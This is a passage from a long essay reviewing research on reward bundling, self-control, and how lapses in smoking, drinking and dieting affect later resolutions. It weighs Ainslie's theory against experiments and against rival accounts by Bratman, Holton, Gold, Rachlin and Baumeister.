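Choosing once for all five dates clearly made a difference. The gap between 33% and 46% was not statistically significant, and in groups of about twenty it amounts to two or three people at most. The mention of later choices may explain little of even the 33%. That figure excludes everyone who preferred the later money at first, so it could only include changes towards patience, and some people will change an answer just because they are asked twice.

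Kirby and Guastello's second experiment used food and had 34 participants. This time the statement about prediction did have a significant effect, as Stein and Madden report in *Choice bundling, unpacked* (2021).

### One decision for several rewards

Bundling also works in animals. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) let eight rats choose between a lever that delivered sugar solution immediately and one that delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Over 72 sessions, they varied the immediate amount from 25 to 150 microlitres. A press delivered the chosen reward once in half the sessions, and three times, in six-second cycles, in the other half before the rat could choose again.

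The rats waited more often when the rewards came in threes, in both the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and the second (p = 0.03). The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres. At any smaller or larger amount, the rats chose the same option nearly every time, whether or not the rewards came in threes.

Adding up hyperbolic values predicts a shift like this. Suppose a rat discounts with k = 1/3 per second, so that 75 microlitres now is worth as much to it as 150 after three seconds. If each reward comes three times, the immediate one must be about 90 microlitres to match the delayed one. This shift doesn't require the rat to have any idea of its own character, and experimenters can't tell a rat that its choices predict one another, so the experiment is evidence only about bundling.

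People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which complicated human experiments on bundling because someone who chooses for a whole series is also choosing between larger totals. Stein and Madden removed this problem by keeping the totals fixed. They asked 252 people online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, with each sum paid whole or split into three or nine equal instalments. They then adjusted the delay until each person found the two options about equally good.

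People would wait an average of 266 days for $1,000 in a single payment. With three instalments, they accepted a delay of 443 days before the first payment and between payments, and with nine, 715 days. Bundling accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the answers (partial eta squared of 0.103), after setting aside stable differences between people.

An exponential discounter would have accepted the same delay however many instalments there were. For a hyperbolic discounter, the delay should grow by a factor of about 1.5 with three instalments and 2.5 with nine, whatever the value of k. The average factors were close to this, at 1.7 and 2.7, but the formula did much worse for individuals. For a person one standard deviation from the average error, it was off by a factor of about seven with three instalments and about nine with nine instalments. The money was also hypothetical, and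 some of the schedules were longer than the participants' remaining lifetimes.

Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, tried a similar task with 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. Half chose between hypothetical gains and half between hypothetical losses. Bundling made both groups give more weight to the later outcome, but the overall effect was smaller than in the general sample (a partial eta squared of 0.035), and nine instalments had no more effect than three.

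The effect was larger for losses. Smokers who faced a series of losses became more willing to accept a smaller loss now to avoid a bigger one later. Stein and colleagues suggest that advice to smokers should therefore emphasize the cumulative harm of continuing, such as years of impaired breathing. This is sensible to try, but it goes beyond their experiment. A doctor can't make one decision determine whether a smoker has the next thousand cigarettes, so the smoker would have to link those choices unaided.

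### Free choices that predict later ones

Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), compared 30 smokers with 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. Everyone faced four choices about real money, two weeks apart. One group made each choice separately. The researchers suggested from the start that a second group think of each choice as part of the series. For a third group, the first choice determined all four.

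Smokers became more patient whether the researchers imposed the link or only suggested it, and the effect grew with experience. Non-smokers didn't change in either case. Hofmeyr and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people who aren't prone to addiction to tend to think in terms of the series already. The result for the suggested link is the best support here for the precedent prediction, because these smokers could choose differently every fortnight. But if the smokers were split evenly, each group had only about ten, so the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

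*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review from 2019, reports that suggesting a link made people more patient in both this experiment and Kirby and Guastello's. This overstates the result of Kirby and Guastello's experiment with money, in which suggesting a link had no statistically significant effect beyond that of telling people the choice would recur.

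Ainslie later became more critical of both experiments, one of which he had helped to run. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) concludes that neither clearly demonstrated bundling in people. Kirby and Guastello told participants that they would contact them again for the later choices but never did. Their statement about prediction also gave away the hypothesis, so people may have chosen patiently to please the experimenter. Hofmeyr and colleagues based later offers on each person's earlier answers, so participants could in principle gain by misstating their preferences.

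Ainslie and colleagues also refuse to count the groups who chose once for the whole series, because people who can't choose differently next time needn't have linked the choices in their own minds. (The rats couldn't choose differently either, yet the same paper accepts them as evidence of bundling.)

Their own experiment involved 230 students at Georgia State University. Each made 70 choices between a sum on one date and a larger sum 28 days later, and could receive real money for one of them. Some students saw single choices. Others saw two or three choices on the same line of the screen, with the second pair of dates starting 35 days after the first. In the free version, they could take the sooner sum in one pair and the later sum in another.

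In the free version, a hyperbolic discounter would tend to take today's money in the first pair and wait in the second, but students chose almost identically in both pairs. An exponential curve described an estimated 29.5% of single choices better than a hyperbolic curve did, and this share rose to 73.7% for series of choices. Ainslie and colleagues take this as the first proper evidence that people bundle choices.

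Greater consistency in the series isn't evidence that the students became more patient. Their estimated discount rates were higher in the series, though not significantly. Someone who takes the sooner sum every time is perfectly consistent, as was the exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 who drank every Friday. Putting two similar choices on one line may also invite the same answer to both. The students settled every payment in one sitting, so none of them had to predict how they would choose in 35 days, which is what matters for the precedent prediction.

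### When people expect to be good next time

Khan and Dhar, in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* (2007), found that people can become less restrained when they think they will show restraint next time, like a drinker whose usual excuse is that he will be sober next Friday. They offered 80 students a free film rental and a choice between highbrow films, which the students considered good for them, and lowbrow films, which were more tempting. Half the students also knew that they would get another rental the following week. Of these, 80% chose a lowbrow film for the coming weekend, compared with 57.5% of the students who knew of only one rental.

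Khan and Dhar repeated the comparison using magazines, snacks and money. In the table, phi measures how strongly the choice was related to which of the two conditions people were in, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

| Tempting option | People compared | Chose it when they knew of one choice | Chose it when they expected the same choice again | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowbrow film | 80 | 57.5% | 80% | 0.24 |
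| Lowbrow magazine | 60 | 53% | 83% | 0.32 |
| Cookie (guilt experiment) | 60 | 57% | 83% | 0.29 |
| Cookie (beliefs experiment) | 80 | 47.5% | 70% | 0.23 |
| 100 rupees now, not 175 in two weeks | 132 | 37% | 64.5% | 0.27 |
| Cookie (consistency experiment) | 60 | 46.6% | 90% | 0.47 |

The results were all significant and in the same direction. With groups of 30 to 70 people, though, a real effect of this size should sometimes fall short of significance, which is a reason to repeat the experiments with larger groups.

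A desire for variety doesn't seem to explain why people who expected a second choice took the tempting option first. If it did, they should have made up for it a week later. But in the magazine experiment, 53% of them chose a lowbrow magazine again in the second week, against 40% of the women who hadn't known there would be a second choice. Over both weeks, the figures were 68% and 47%.

In a further experiment with 66 women, 67% of those asked to predict their choice said they would pick a highbrow magazine the following week, but only 36% of those who actually made the choice picked one. The two groups were different women, so there is no way to tell whether anyone broke her own forecast, but the gap is what one would expect if people plan to choose better in the future and then don't when the time comes.

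Khan and Dhar think that expecting to be good later makes people feel less guilty about indulging now. In one experiment, women rated how guilty they would feel about each of two snacks, a large cookie and a plain fat-free yogurt, before choosing between them. On a seven-point scale, the cookie averaged 4.6 among women who knew of only one choice and 3.2 among those who expected to choose between the same snacks again the next week. The difference in guilt statistically accounted for the difference between the two groups' choices.

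A third group in that experiment expected to choose a film the following week instead of a snack. Of these women, 63% took the cookie, not significantly more than the 57% who took it when they knew of only one choice. Khan and Dhar conclude that only a similar future choice works as an excuse. That is plausible, but with groups of thirty, the difference between 63% and 83% is too small to establish that the kind of future choice mattered.

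The beliefs experiment resembles Monterosso's story of the smoker and the angel. Khan and Dhar told some women which snack they would get the next week, so that today's choice couldn't affect it. Of the women told to expect yogurt, 90% took the cookie now. Of those told to expect a cookie, only 42.5% did, about the same share as when women knew of only one choice.

Ainslie's lecture audiences had seen no reason for the smoker to refuse a cigarette, whether her future was smoke-free or not. The women who expected yogurt behaved as those audiences would predict, but the women who expected a cookie did not. The promise of yogurt nearly doubled the share who took the cookie, even though one yogurt doesn't settle a person's diet. This counts against a possible defense of the theory, that the women who expected a cookie still had a record to protect because one snack doesn't settle a diet. The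 women seem to have weighed one week's snack against the next, as if a healthy snack could make up for an unhealthy one.

A cookie may not be much of a temptation. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers don't regard choosing a tasty food over a healthy one as a failure of self-control unless the choice goes against a long-term goal and they expect to regret it. Khan and Dhar's participants did expect more guilt from the cookie than from the yogurt, but perhaps few of them had a rule about cookies. This objection is weaker against the rupee experiment, in which participants chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one.

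### Whether people take themselves to be consistent

Khan and Dhar's last experiment partly reconciles their results with the earlier ones. They told one group that it would choose between the cookie and the yogurt again next week, and repeated Kirby and Guastello's point that today's choice was the best indicator of next week's. In this group, 53% took the cookie, compared with 90% of those who expected a second choice but heard nothing about consistency.

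People can excuse a lapse today by expecting to make amends next week. That excuse largely disappears if they think they will act next week as they act today.

The comparison with a single choice is less favorable to Ainslie. Of the people who knew of only one choice, 46.6% took the cookie, so the reminder about consistency made people no more restrained than if nobody had mentioned next week. But dieters know there will be more cookies. If they would otherwise expect another chance next week, the fall from 90% to 53% is the relevant comparison.

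Kirby and Guastello's participants sometimes became more patient when told only that the choice would recur, while Khan and Dhar's became less patient when told much the same thing. This may be because expecting five choices affects people differently from expecting two, or because the 33% who switched would have wavered anyway.

The two sets of experiments also disagree about who responds. In Cape Town, smokers changed and non-smokers didn't, supposedly because non-smokers already thought of their choices as a series. In Khan and Dhar's experiment with rupees, the people who scored high on self-control were the ones who changed, and for the worse. When they knew of only one choice, 21% took the immediate money, but 64% took it when they expected another choice a month later. Among people who scored low, the figures were 70% and 65%. If self-controlled people already treat each choice as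 a precedent, news of a second one should not have made them so much less patient. (Khan and Dhar describe the two groups as a split at the median, yet one had 92 people and the other 40, so the contrast deserves some caution.)

Ainslie's calculations also leave out the effect of guilt. In them, being sure of later sober Fridays adds as much to the value of drinking tonight as to the value of abstaining, so it shouldn't change the drinker's choice. But if guilt takes 12 units off a drink worth 60, the drink is worth 48 and he prefers the sober evening, worth 50. If expecting to be sober next Friday halves his guilt, the drink is worth 54 and he takes it. Confidence in his future restraint can therefore make a person less restrained now, unless he also believes that drinking tonight would reduce that confidence.

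Ainslie and colleagues' objection to Kirby and Guastello's wording also applies to Khan and Dhar's last experiment, because participants may have taken the statement about consistency as a hint to choose the yogurt. An experimenter could avoid the hint by asking people, some time before they choose, how likely they are to hold out next time if they hold out today, and how likely if they give in. If people treat today's choice as a precedent, those who report a large difference between the two likelihoods will be the ones who wait.

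## What happens after real lapses in smoking, drinking and dieting

Ainslie's theory also predicts that a lapse will lower people's forecast of their own conduct, and that those whose forecast falls furthest will lapse again soonest. Smokers who are trying to quit are the easiest people to test this on, since most of them slip sooner or later and cigarettes are easy to count. In several studies, they carried pocket computers and reported each lapse within minutes, which left little time for their memory of it to become distorted.

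### The abstinence violation effect

Clinicians already had their own explanation of why one cigarette so often leads to another, the abstinence violation effect, which the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon described in *Relapse Prevention* (1985). Someone who breaks a vow of abstinence feels guilty, blames themselves and loses confidence, and these reactions bring on the next lapse. As Kirchner (2008) explains in *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation*, the strength of the effect should depend on what the person thinks caused the lapse. A smoker who blames a terrible day at work should get over it easily, but one who blames a lack of willpower should react much worse, because that cause will persist and affect everything else he tries. Marlatt compared this reaction to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel, and try to remove, when their actions conflict with their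 intentions.

This account overlaps with Ainslie's on the matter of confidence. Psychologists use the term self-efficacy for a person's confidence that they can do something, and a smoker's confidence that he can abstain is the closest thing anyone has measured to the forecasts in the running example. (The match isn't exact. The gap between two forecasts, one for each choice, is what holds the drinker back, and researchers have asked smokers for only a single rating.)

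The two accounts disagree about guilt. Marlatt and Gordon hold that guilt and self-blame help turn a lapse into a relapse. In Ainslie's theory, a lapse leads to relapse by lowering the person's expectation that they will keep the rule. Guilt might even help, because someone who expects to feel guilty has one more reason to refuse next time. Suppose one drinker shrugs off Friday's whiskey but concludes that he will probably drink next Friday too, while another feels terrible but is sure it was a one-off. Ainslie's theory implies that the first is more likely to relapse.

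### How often a lapse becomes a relapse

*Predictors of smoking relapse among self-quitters* (1992) followed 235 adults for a year after they tried to stop smoking on their own. About 62% had relapsed within two weeks. Those who smoked at all after quitting had a 95% probability of returning to their regular smoking pattern. Other studies give figures of around 85% to 90%.

The return to regular smoking is often slow. *Experimental model of smoking re-exposure* (Chornock, Stitzer and colleagues, 1992) cites research by Thomas Brandon and colleagues in which 47% of people who lapsed had a second cigarette within 24 hours. But an average of 41 days passed between the first cigarette and regular smoking, and the gap varied greatly between people. If the first cigarette made the rule collapse completely, most people would not struggle for weeks before smoking regularly again.

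Kirchner's figures look far more hopeful. Of 203 smokers who lapsed during a seven-week trial, only 28 (14%) relapsed. But Kirchner counted a relapse only when someone smoked at least five cigarettes a day for three days running. Everyone in the trial also had counselling, and more than half had a nicotine patch as well. Most of the other 175 did not return to abstinence either. Those 175 averaged about eight lapses each, and a third smoked on at least ten occasions.

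*Within-person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* (Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 61 studies that tracked quitters in real time. Definitions of relapse varied widely, so a smoker who has a few cigarettes every Saturday could count as relapsed in one study and recovering in another. Perhaps one in ten smokers who lapse returns to lasting abstinence within the same attempt. Many of the others try again later.

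### Reactions recorded within minutes

In *Progression from a smoking lapse to relapse* (1996), Saul Shiffman and colleagues had 133 people record their first lapse and their reactions to it on a palm-top computer, then followed them for three months. Confidence, feelings about the lapse and beliefs about its cause generally did not predict who relapsed. But people who felt like giving up their attempt to quit after the first lapse had a second one sooner, as did more dependent smokers and people who had lapsed under stress. People who had lapsed while eating or drinking took longer. The amount people smoked and how rewarding they found it made no difference.

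In *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations*, Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues (1997) compared 105 people who had recently lapsed with 35 who had stayed abstinent. After a lapse, people felt guilty and discouraged and lost confidence. Those who thought they could have controlled the cause felt guiltier than the others but didn't lose more confidence. Marlatt and Gordon had expected these parts of the supposed effect to increase together.

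Resisting a temptation didn't raise people's confidence either. This is a problem for Ainslie as well as for Marlatt and Gordon, who all expect success to strengthen people's belief in their own restraint. But these people may have expected to resist and so learned little from it, as the drinker learns little from refusing a warm beer.

Gwaltney and colleagues measured confidence every day in 305 smokers who had stopped. Low confidence on one day predicted a first lapse on the next. After a lapse, changes in daily confidence predicted relapse, even after the researchers allowed for how much people were currently smoking. This supports Ainslie better than the 1996 results do, perhaps because daily ratings capture changes in a smoker's forecast that a single rating after the first lapse misses.

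Kirchner followed the same trial's 203 lapsers from each lapse to the next. The trial's counsellors had deliberately avoided discussing the abstinence violation effect, so they had not taught anyone how a lapse should feel. After a lapse, people rated each reaction from 0 to 10. The table shows what a high rating, or a rise since the previous lapse, predicted about the time to the next lapse.

| Reaction | High after the first lapse | High after a later lapse | Rising from lapse to lapse |
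|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in abstaining | Slower | Slower | Slower |
| Feeling like giving up | Faster | Faster | No clear link |
| Guilt | No clear link | No clear link | Slower |
| Self-blame | No clear link | Slower, increasingly as lapses mounted up | No clear link |
| Negative mood | No clear link | No clear link | Faster |

Each extra point of confidence after the first lapse was associated with a 7% lower rate of further lapses, so a smoker five points more confident than another would lapse at a rate about 30% lower. Each extra point of feeling like giving up was associated with a 6% higher rate. No reaction to the first lapse predicted full relapse, but there were only 28 relapses, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

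Where guilt and self-blame made any difference, people who felt them more held out longer, the opposite of what Marlatt and Gordon predicted. Perhaps guilt is a sign that someone still takes the rule seriously. People in a generally bad mood did hold out for less time, so the part of the theory about feelings isn't entirely wrong. But in the studies Perski and colleagues pooled, bad feelings had no clear relation to whether people lapsed. Cravings were related to lapsing, and cues such as available cigarettes were related more strongly. The distress of failing doesn't seem to last. *What if I fail?* (2025), a meta-analysis of mental health during attempts to quit, found that depressive symptoms fell or stayed the same in 45 studies of people whose attempts failed, and possibly got worse in one.

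The timing of the lapses resembles the feedback between a falling forecast and a shrinking stake. In Kirchner's data, the rate of lapsing rose by 23% with each of the first five lapses and by 10% with each of the next five, then levelled off at about one lapse a day. Confidence also fell over the first ten lapses and then stabilised. But a returning dependence on nicotine could produce the same pattern, and some details fit the theory less well. For example, smoking more cigarettes in a single lapse lowered people's confidence, but they then took slightly longer to lapse again, possibly because they had had enough nicotine for a while.

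A low confidence rating may also be a symptom of craving, and the craving may lead a smoker to his next cigarette whatever he believes about himself. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, a review of the field, cites a study in which smokers' confidence declined as their urge to smoke grew and dropped abruptly as the urge peaked. Gwaltney and colleagues' allowance for current smoking deals with only part of this problem.

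### Lapses that experimenters assigned

People who lapse were probably more likely to relapse anyway, since they may be more dependent, more stressed, or living with another smoker. In that case, even a 95% relapse rate after a first cigarette doesn't prove that the cigarette did any harm. To find out whether it did, researchers have to decide at random who lapses.

Chornock and colleagues studied 67 smokers who had gone three days without a cigarette. They told 30 of them to smoke five cigarettes over the next few hours and 37 to abstain. After that, everyone was free to smoke but encouraged not to. By the next day, 10% of those told to smoke and 30% of those told to abstain were abstinent. By the end of the eight-day study, 0% and 16% were. The evidence is weak because a single puff counted as a relapse, more than half of each group had relapsed within hours, and the groups' overall survival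 curves did not differ significantly.

Later experiments found clearer effects with fewer cigarettes. Shadel and colleagues, in *Lapse-induced surges in craving influence relapse in adult smokers* (2011), had some of 63 recent quitters smoke two cigarettes of their favorite brand while the rest waited for half an hour. Over the next two weeks, those who had smoked relapsed at about twice the rate of the others, though the true rate could have been anywhere from barely higher to four times as high. Relapse was defined as smoking on seven consecutive days. Bursts of craving accounted for part of the difference. Muench, Malloy and Juliano, in *Lower Self-Efficacy and Greater Depressive Symptoms Predict Greater Failure to Recover* (2020), assigned some of 54 smokers to smoke one cigarette. This multiplied their risk of smoking in the following 24 hours by 2.5, although everyone could earn money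 by abstaining.

So a lapse does cause some relapses. Juliano, Donny and colleagues (2006), in *Experimental evidence for a causal relationship between smoking lapse and relapse*, also tested whether nicotine was responsible. Their volunteers, who had agreed to a practice attempt at quitting, went four days without smoking. The researchers then had one group smoke five ordinary cigarettes, a second group smoke five with almost no nicotine, and a third group smoke nothing. *Why does a lapse in smoking cessation so often lead to a relapse?* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, gives the share of each group still abstaining six days later:

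| Assigned lapse | Still abstaining after six days |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary cigarettes | 45% |
| Five cigarettes with almost no nicotine | 40% |
| None | 70% |

Among people who were not assigned a lapse, 30% smoked within six days, compared with 55% to 60% of those who were. So roughly half of the people who went back to smoking after an assigned lapse would probably have done so anyway.

The nicotine in the cigarettes made no significant difference. This counts against purely chemical accounts such as the one in *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction*, in which the nicotine from one cigarette undoes the brain's adjustments to abstinence and brings craving back almost at full strength. But nicotine still matters. In *Analyzing milestones in smoking cessation* (2006), a report on what appears to be the trial Kirchner used, a high-dose nicotine patch helped smokers achieve abstinence and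 then avoid a first lapse. Kirchner found that among smokers who lapsed, those wearing the patch had further lapses at about half the rate of those wearing a placebo patch. A steady supply of nicotine relieves withdrawal, and that seems to matter more than the dose in one cigarette.

A cigarette without nicotine still looks, feels and tastes like a cigarette, and those sensations may revive craving on their own, so self-doubt may not account for everything the drug doesn't explain. An assigned lapse is also a poor precedent, because a smoker who has a cigarette on a researcher's instructions learns almost nothing about how she would handle a free choice. This fits the results of Chornock's experiment, in which the volunteers who smoked felt guiltier than the others but were no less confident of staying abstinent.

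These experiments therefore show that a lapse can lead to relapse without any loss of confidence, but not how much a freely chosen lapse adds to the risk. An experimenter could help answer this by offering quitters a cigarette so tempting that almost all of them took it, then telling half of them that almost everyone does. Both groups would have smoked the same cigarette, but only the group told this would have a good reason not to blame themselves.

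In Muench and colleagues' study, the lapse did much more harm to people who had reported low confidence after quitting, and to people with more symptoms of depression. The statistical evidence for the difference by confidence was weak (p = 0.044), and both groups were small. It does fit the longer version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, in which a person who trusts his own willpower can keep going after a doubtful lapse that would make a less confident person give up.

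### Drinkers and the first drink

Marlatt had tried much earlier to separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one is drinking it. In 1973 he and two colleagues gave 32 alcoholics and 32 social drinkers as much as they wanted of a drink to taste and rate. Some got vodka and tonic and others got plain tonic, and the researchers told half of each group that the drink contained vodka and the other half that it didn't. Both alcoholics and social drinkers drank more when they believed it contained vodka, and whether it did made little difference. This fits Ainslie's description of people who abstain firmly until the first drink and then expect to lose control. But these alcoholics weren't trying to abstain, so they had no rule to break.

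Mark Muraven and colleagues (2005) studied people who did have a rule, though a milder one. Social drinkers used handheld computers to report their drinking, including whether they had gone over a limit they had set themselves. The worse they felt in the morning about the night before, the more they tended to drink that evening. This is closer to what Marlatt and Gordon described than the results of the smoking studies, in which guilt either made no difference or went with holding out longer. The difference may be that a limit on drinks is easier to redraw than a ban on cigarettes, and that a drink is also a quick way to stop feeling bad about drinking.

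### Dieters and the what-the-hell effect

In 1975 Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave students no milkshake, one milkshake or two, and then asked them to taste some ice cream and eat as much as they liked. After the milkshakes, habitual dieters ate more ice cream, while people who didn't usually restrict their eating ate less. Janet Polivy found soon afterwards that dieters ate more when they thought they had just eaten something fattening, whether or not it was. Herman and Polivy later named this the what-the-hell effect, in which a dieter who has already spoiled the day's diet sees no reason to hold back until tomorrow.

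Popular accounts often explain the effect by guilt, as Marlatt and Gordon do. Guideposts' *Learn to accept forgiveness* quotes the psychologist Kelly McGonigal, who calls it "an attempt to escape the bad feelings that follow a setback." In Herman and Polivy's account, the dieter need not feel guilty. She takes a second helping because she has already missed her target for the day and stopping now wouldn't change that.

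A setback could also do damage in other ways. In three studies of eating, exercise and saving, ten Broeke and Adriaanse asked people about a recent setback or success, and measured how far they still intended to control themselves, how confident they were that they could, and how useful they thought it would be. In Ainslie's theory, confidence affects how useful self-control seems, because a drinker who doubts that he will stay sober later gets less out of abstaining tonight. In the what-the-hell effect, even a dieter who is entirely confident about tomorrow sees no use in restraint for the rest of the day.

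Such a dieter's rule hasn't collapsed in the sense used here. It still applies the next day, so the damage is limited to one day, as a lapse district would limit it. But if the rule allows unlimited eating after any slip, a few bad days a week could undo the diet even while the dieter still believes in the rule.

Other laboratories have found the what-the-hell effect many times when they identified dieters with Herman and Polivy's own questionnaire, but often not when they used other questionnaires. One likely reason is that Herman and Polivy's questionnaire also picks out people who are prone to overeat, and they might eat more after a milkshake whether or not they were dieting. The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker still. When Janet Tomiyama and colleagues (2009) had people track what they ate in daily life, those who broke their diets did not go on to overeat. Being offered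 free ice cream right after two milkshakes, as in the laboratory, may make it unusually easy to give up on a diet.

### Broken streaks

Many apps now count how many days in a row someone has exercised or practised a language. In seven studies reported in *On or Off Track* (2023), Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one. This was true even when people had done exactly the same things and only the log's display differed. The difference was larger when people blamed themselves for breaking the streak, and smaller when they could repair it.

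This is hard to explain by what people had learned about their own will, since their behavior was the same whichever log they saw. Silverman and Barasch think keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself. Someone who misses day 41 has then lost what they were protecting, even if they are just as sure as before that they could exercise tomorrow. A long record of sobriety may motivate people partly in this way, and that motivation would disappear with the first drink, whatever the drinker concluded about their character.

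The same explanation may account for part of Sharif and Shu's results with emergency reserves, since the walkers who used a skip still saw an unbroken row of blue bars.

### Teaching people that a lapse is only a slip

Marlatt and Gordon concluded from their theory that if guilt and despair turn a lapse into a relapse, therapists should teach people beforehand to see a lapse as a single mistake they can recover from. Programmes based on their work still teach this. *How a Fully Automated eHealth Program Simulates Three Therapeutic Processes* describes an online course for smokers that compares a lapse to a punctured tyre, after which a driver can either give up on the journey or repair the tyre and drive on. Before the quit day, the course teaches users to respond to a lapse by noticing that they are smoking, choosing whether to keep smoking or keep quitting, acting on that choice, and carrying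 on.

But teaching that helps people after a lapse could also make the lapse more likely, as with the drinker who expects to forgive himself. A randomized trial compared a treatment that insisted on absolute abstinence with one that taught relapse prevention. The researchers expected the relapse-prevention group to do worse at first but relapse less later. After a year, the two groups had similar rates of abstinence. The more lenient teaching seems to have brought neither great harm nor clear benefit.

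Larger reviews are no more encouraging about smoking. Jennifer Irvin and colleagues (1999) combined 26 studies of relapse prevention and found that it helped overall, most with alcohol and much less with smoking. A 2019 Cochrane review by Jonathan Livingstone-Banks and colleagues found no good evidence that behavioral programmes keep people who have recently stopped smoking from relapsing, though taking the drug varenicline for longer did help. Most of the programmes in these reviews also taught people to spot and avoid tempting situations, so the reviews don't isolate the effect of changing how people view a lapse.

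Support from other people may help more. In *Using WhatsApp and Facebook Online Social Groups for Smoking Relapse Prevention*, a pilot trial with 136 recent quitters, 17% of those in a WhatsApp discussion group had relapsed after two months, compared with 43% of the control group. After six months the figures were 41% and 61%. However, a smoker who has to report to a group is no longer relying on a personal rule alone.

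Some people see a lapse as harmless without being taught to. Notley, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse*, interviewed 40 people in Britain who had taken up e-cigarettes to stop smoking. The interviewees tended to explain away an occasional cigarette rather than take it as a sign of failure. Vaping may give them something to fall back on, since someone who has smoked at a party can still think of himself as a vaper the next morning. But the interviews were with people who vaped, so they may well have missed people who had gone from an occasional cigarette to twenty a day and stopped vaping.

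In the most direct test of forgiveness, Claire Adams and Mark Leary (2007) had women eat a doughnut and then taste some sweets, supposedly for a separate study. Before the tasting, the experimenter told some of them not to be hard on themselves, because everyone eats unhealthily sometimes. Among women who were strict about their diets, those who heard this ate fewer sweets than those who didn't. The experiment was small and covered only a single afternoon, but it varied how women thought about a lapse while keeping the lapse itself the same.

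Adams and Leary spoke to the women after they had eaten the doughnut, when fear of guilt could no longer stop them. They didn't test whether the same women would accept the next doughnut more readily. A therapist could try to get the benefit without the risk by not mentioning forgiveness until a patient lapses, but this would work properly only once, because at the next temptation the patient would know what the therapist would say.

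## Other explanations of how resolutions hold and fail

In Ainslie's theory, a lapse does damage by changing how people expect themselves to behave. Other theories explain resolutions without these expectations, and in most of them a single lapse matters less or matters for a different reason.

### Plans and refusing to reconsider

Michael Bratman, who objected that later selves cannot retaliate, starts his own account from the usefulness of plans. People can't think everything through at the moment of acting, so they settle some matters in advance and make other arrangements that depend on them. A drinker who has planned a sober Friday can offer to drive his friends home. Bratman later added that the prospect of regret can give someone a reason to stick to a plan, which fits ordinary temptation well because people usually feel the regret the next morning. After a lapse, the drinker still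 has all his reasons for the plan, plus some fresh regret, so he should go back to it. Ainslie suggests that people may partly regret having damaged their power to keep resolutions. If so, Bratman's account also depends on precedent.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a stricter view called resolute choice. He considered it rational to carry out the plan that looked best at the start, even when something else looks better later, because people who do this fare better overall than people who decide afresh at every moment. On this view, a lapse is an irrational act that gives the person no reason to commit another. Natalie Gold objects in *Guard against temptation* (2021) that McClennen takes for granted whose benefit counts. The drinker at the bar can ask why he should serve his whole life's interests instead of this evening's.

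Richard Holton argues that willpower is the effort of not reconsidering a resolution, which he defines as an intention that someone forms to withstand desires they expect to have later. On this view, when a friend offers the drinker a whiskey, he says no without weighing it up. Resisting often does feel like this, and the theory explains why people who start to debate with themselves so often lose. But Gold points out that as soon as the drinker remembers his resolution, he can work out that he probably now wants the drink. Holton also accepts that someone who has reopened the question can rationally change their mind, so the resolution no longer helps. Yet some people reopen the question and still refuse. William James described a drunkard who saves himself by keeping in mind that the right name for what he is about to do is "being a drunkard".

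If Holton is right, the drinker lapsed because he let himself reconsider, and the remedy is to stop reconsidering. He may need a new resolution, but he has no particular reason to think he is less likely to keep it.

### The whole person and the whole pattern

Gold also treats a person as a series of selves, but without the threat that makes them cooperate in the bargaining account. Suppose someone having coffee would rather eat one biscuit than none, and none than two. She foresees that after the first biscuit she will want a second. Standard decision theory then implies that she shouldn't start, although at every moment she prefers one biscuit to none.

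Gold's solution uses team reasoning, in which each member of a group asks "What should we do?" and then does their share. A person can ask what she should do over the whole afternoon, and conclude that her part at this moment is to leave the second biscuit alone. She doesn't have to believe that eating it would make her eat more tomorrow. Gold thinks of an intention as a plan that an earlier self made and left in memory, like a football coach's instructions to players. Remembering the plan may prompt the later self to consider the longer term.

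Nobody takes the longer view every time, so Gold's planner allows for the chance that a later self won't. Many goals also have a threshold. Suppose a student must study on at least eight of the next ten evenings to pass an exam, and has a 0.9 chance of studying on any given evening. Her chance of passing is 0.93. It falls to 0.77 if she misses the first evening, to 0.43 if she also misses the second, and to zero if she misses a third, even though her confidence that she will study on any given evening stays at 0.9. The first lapse lowers her chance of passing a little, but the third leaves her no reason to study, like the dieter who has already missed the day's target.

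Gold concedes that giving in is also rational for someone who thinks only as their present self, and that reasoning about how to reach one's goals can't settle whether to think that way. The theory therefore explains how people can resist temptation but not when they will.

The psychologist Howard Rachlin thought that people can value a whole pattern of behavior more than its parts, so that one drink spoils a sober month as a wrong note spoils a symphony. In 1995 Eric Siegel and Rachlin reported that pigeons nearly always took the smaller, sooner food when a single peck determined the choice. When the birds had to peck 31 times and only the last peck counted, they took the larger, later food much more often, apparently because they tended to finish a run they had begun. On this view, a lapse should hurt most when it interrupts a long run, which fits how people react to broken streaks. But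 Ainslie asks why the pattern would control what a person does. A drinker can admire a sober year and still want tonight's drink, especially if a year with one exception looks nearly as good.

### Strength that runs out and cravings that grow

Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in the 1990s that willpower is a limited supply, like the strength of a muscle. In their best-known experiment, they sat hungry students in front of freshly baked cookies and then gave them an unsolvable puzzle. Students who had to eat radishes instead of the cookies gave up after about 8 minutes, while those allowed the cookies kept going for about 19. The theory would explain why people break diets at the end of a hard day. It also implies that a lapse does no harm in itself, since a drinker who gives in has used up less willpower and should do as well as before after a night's rest.

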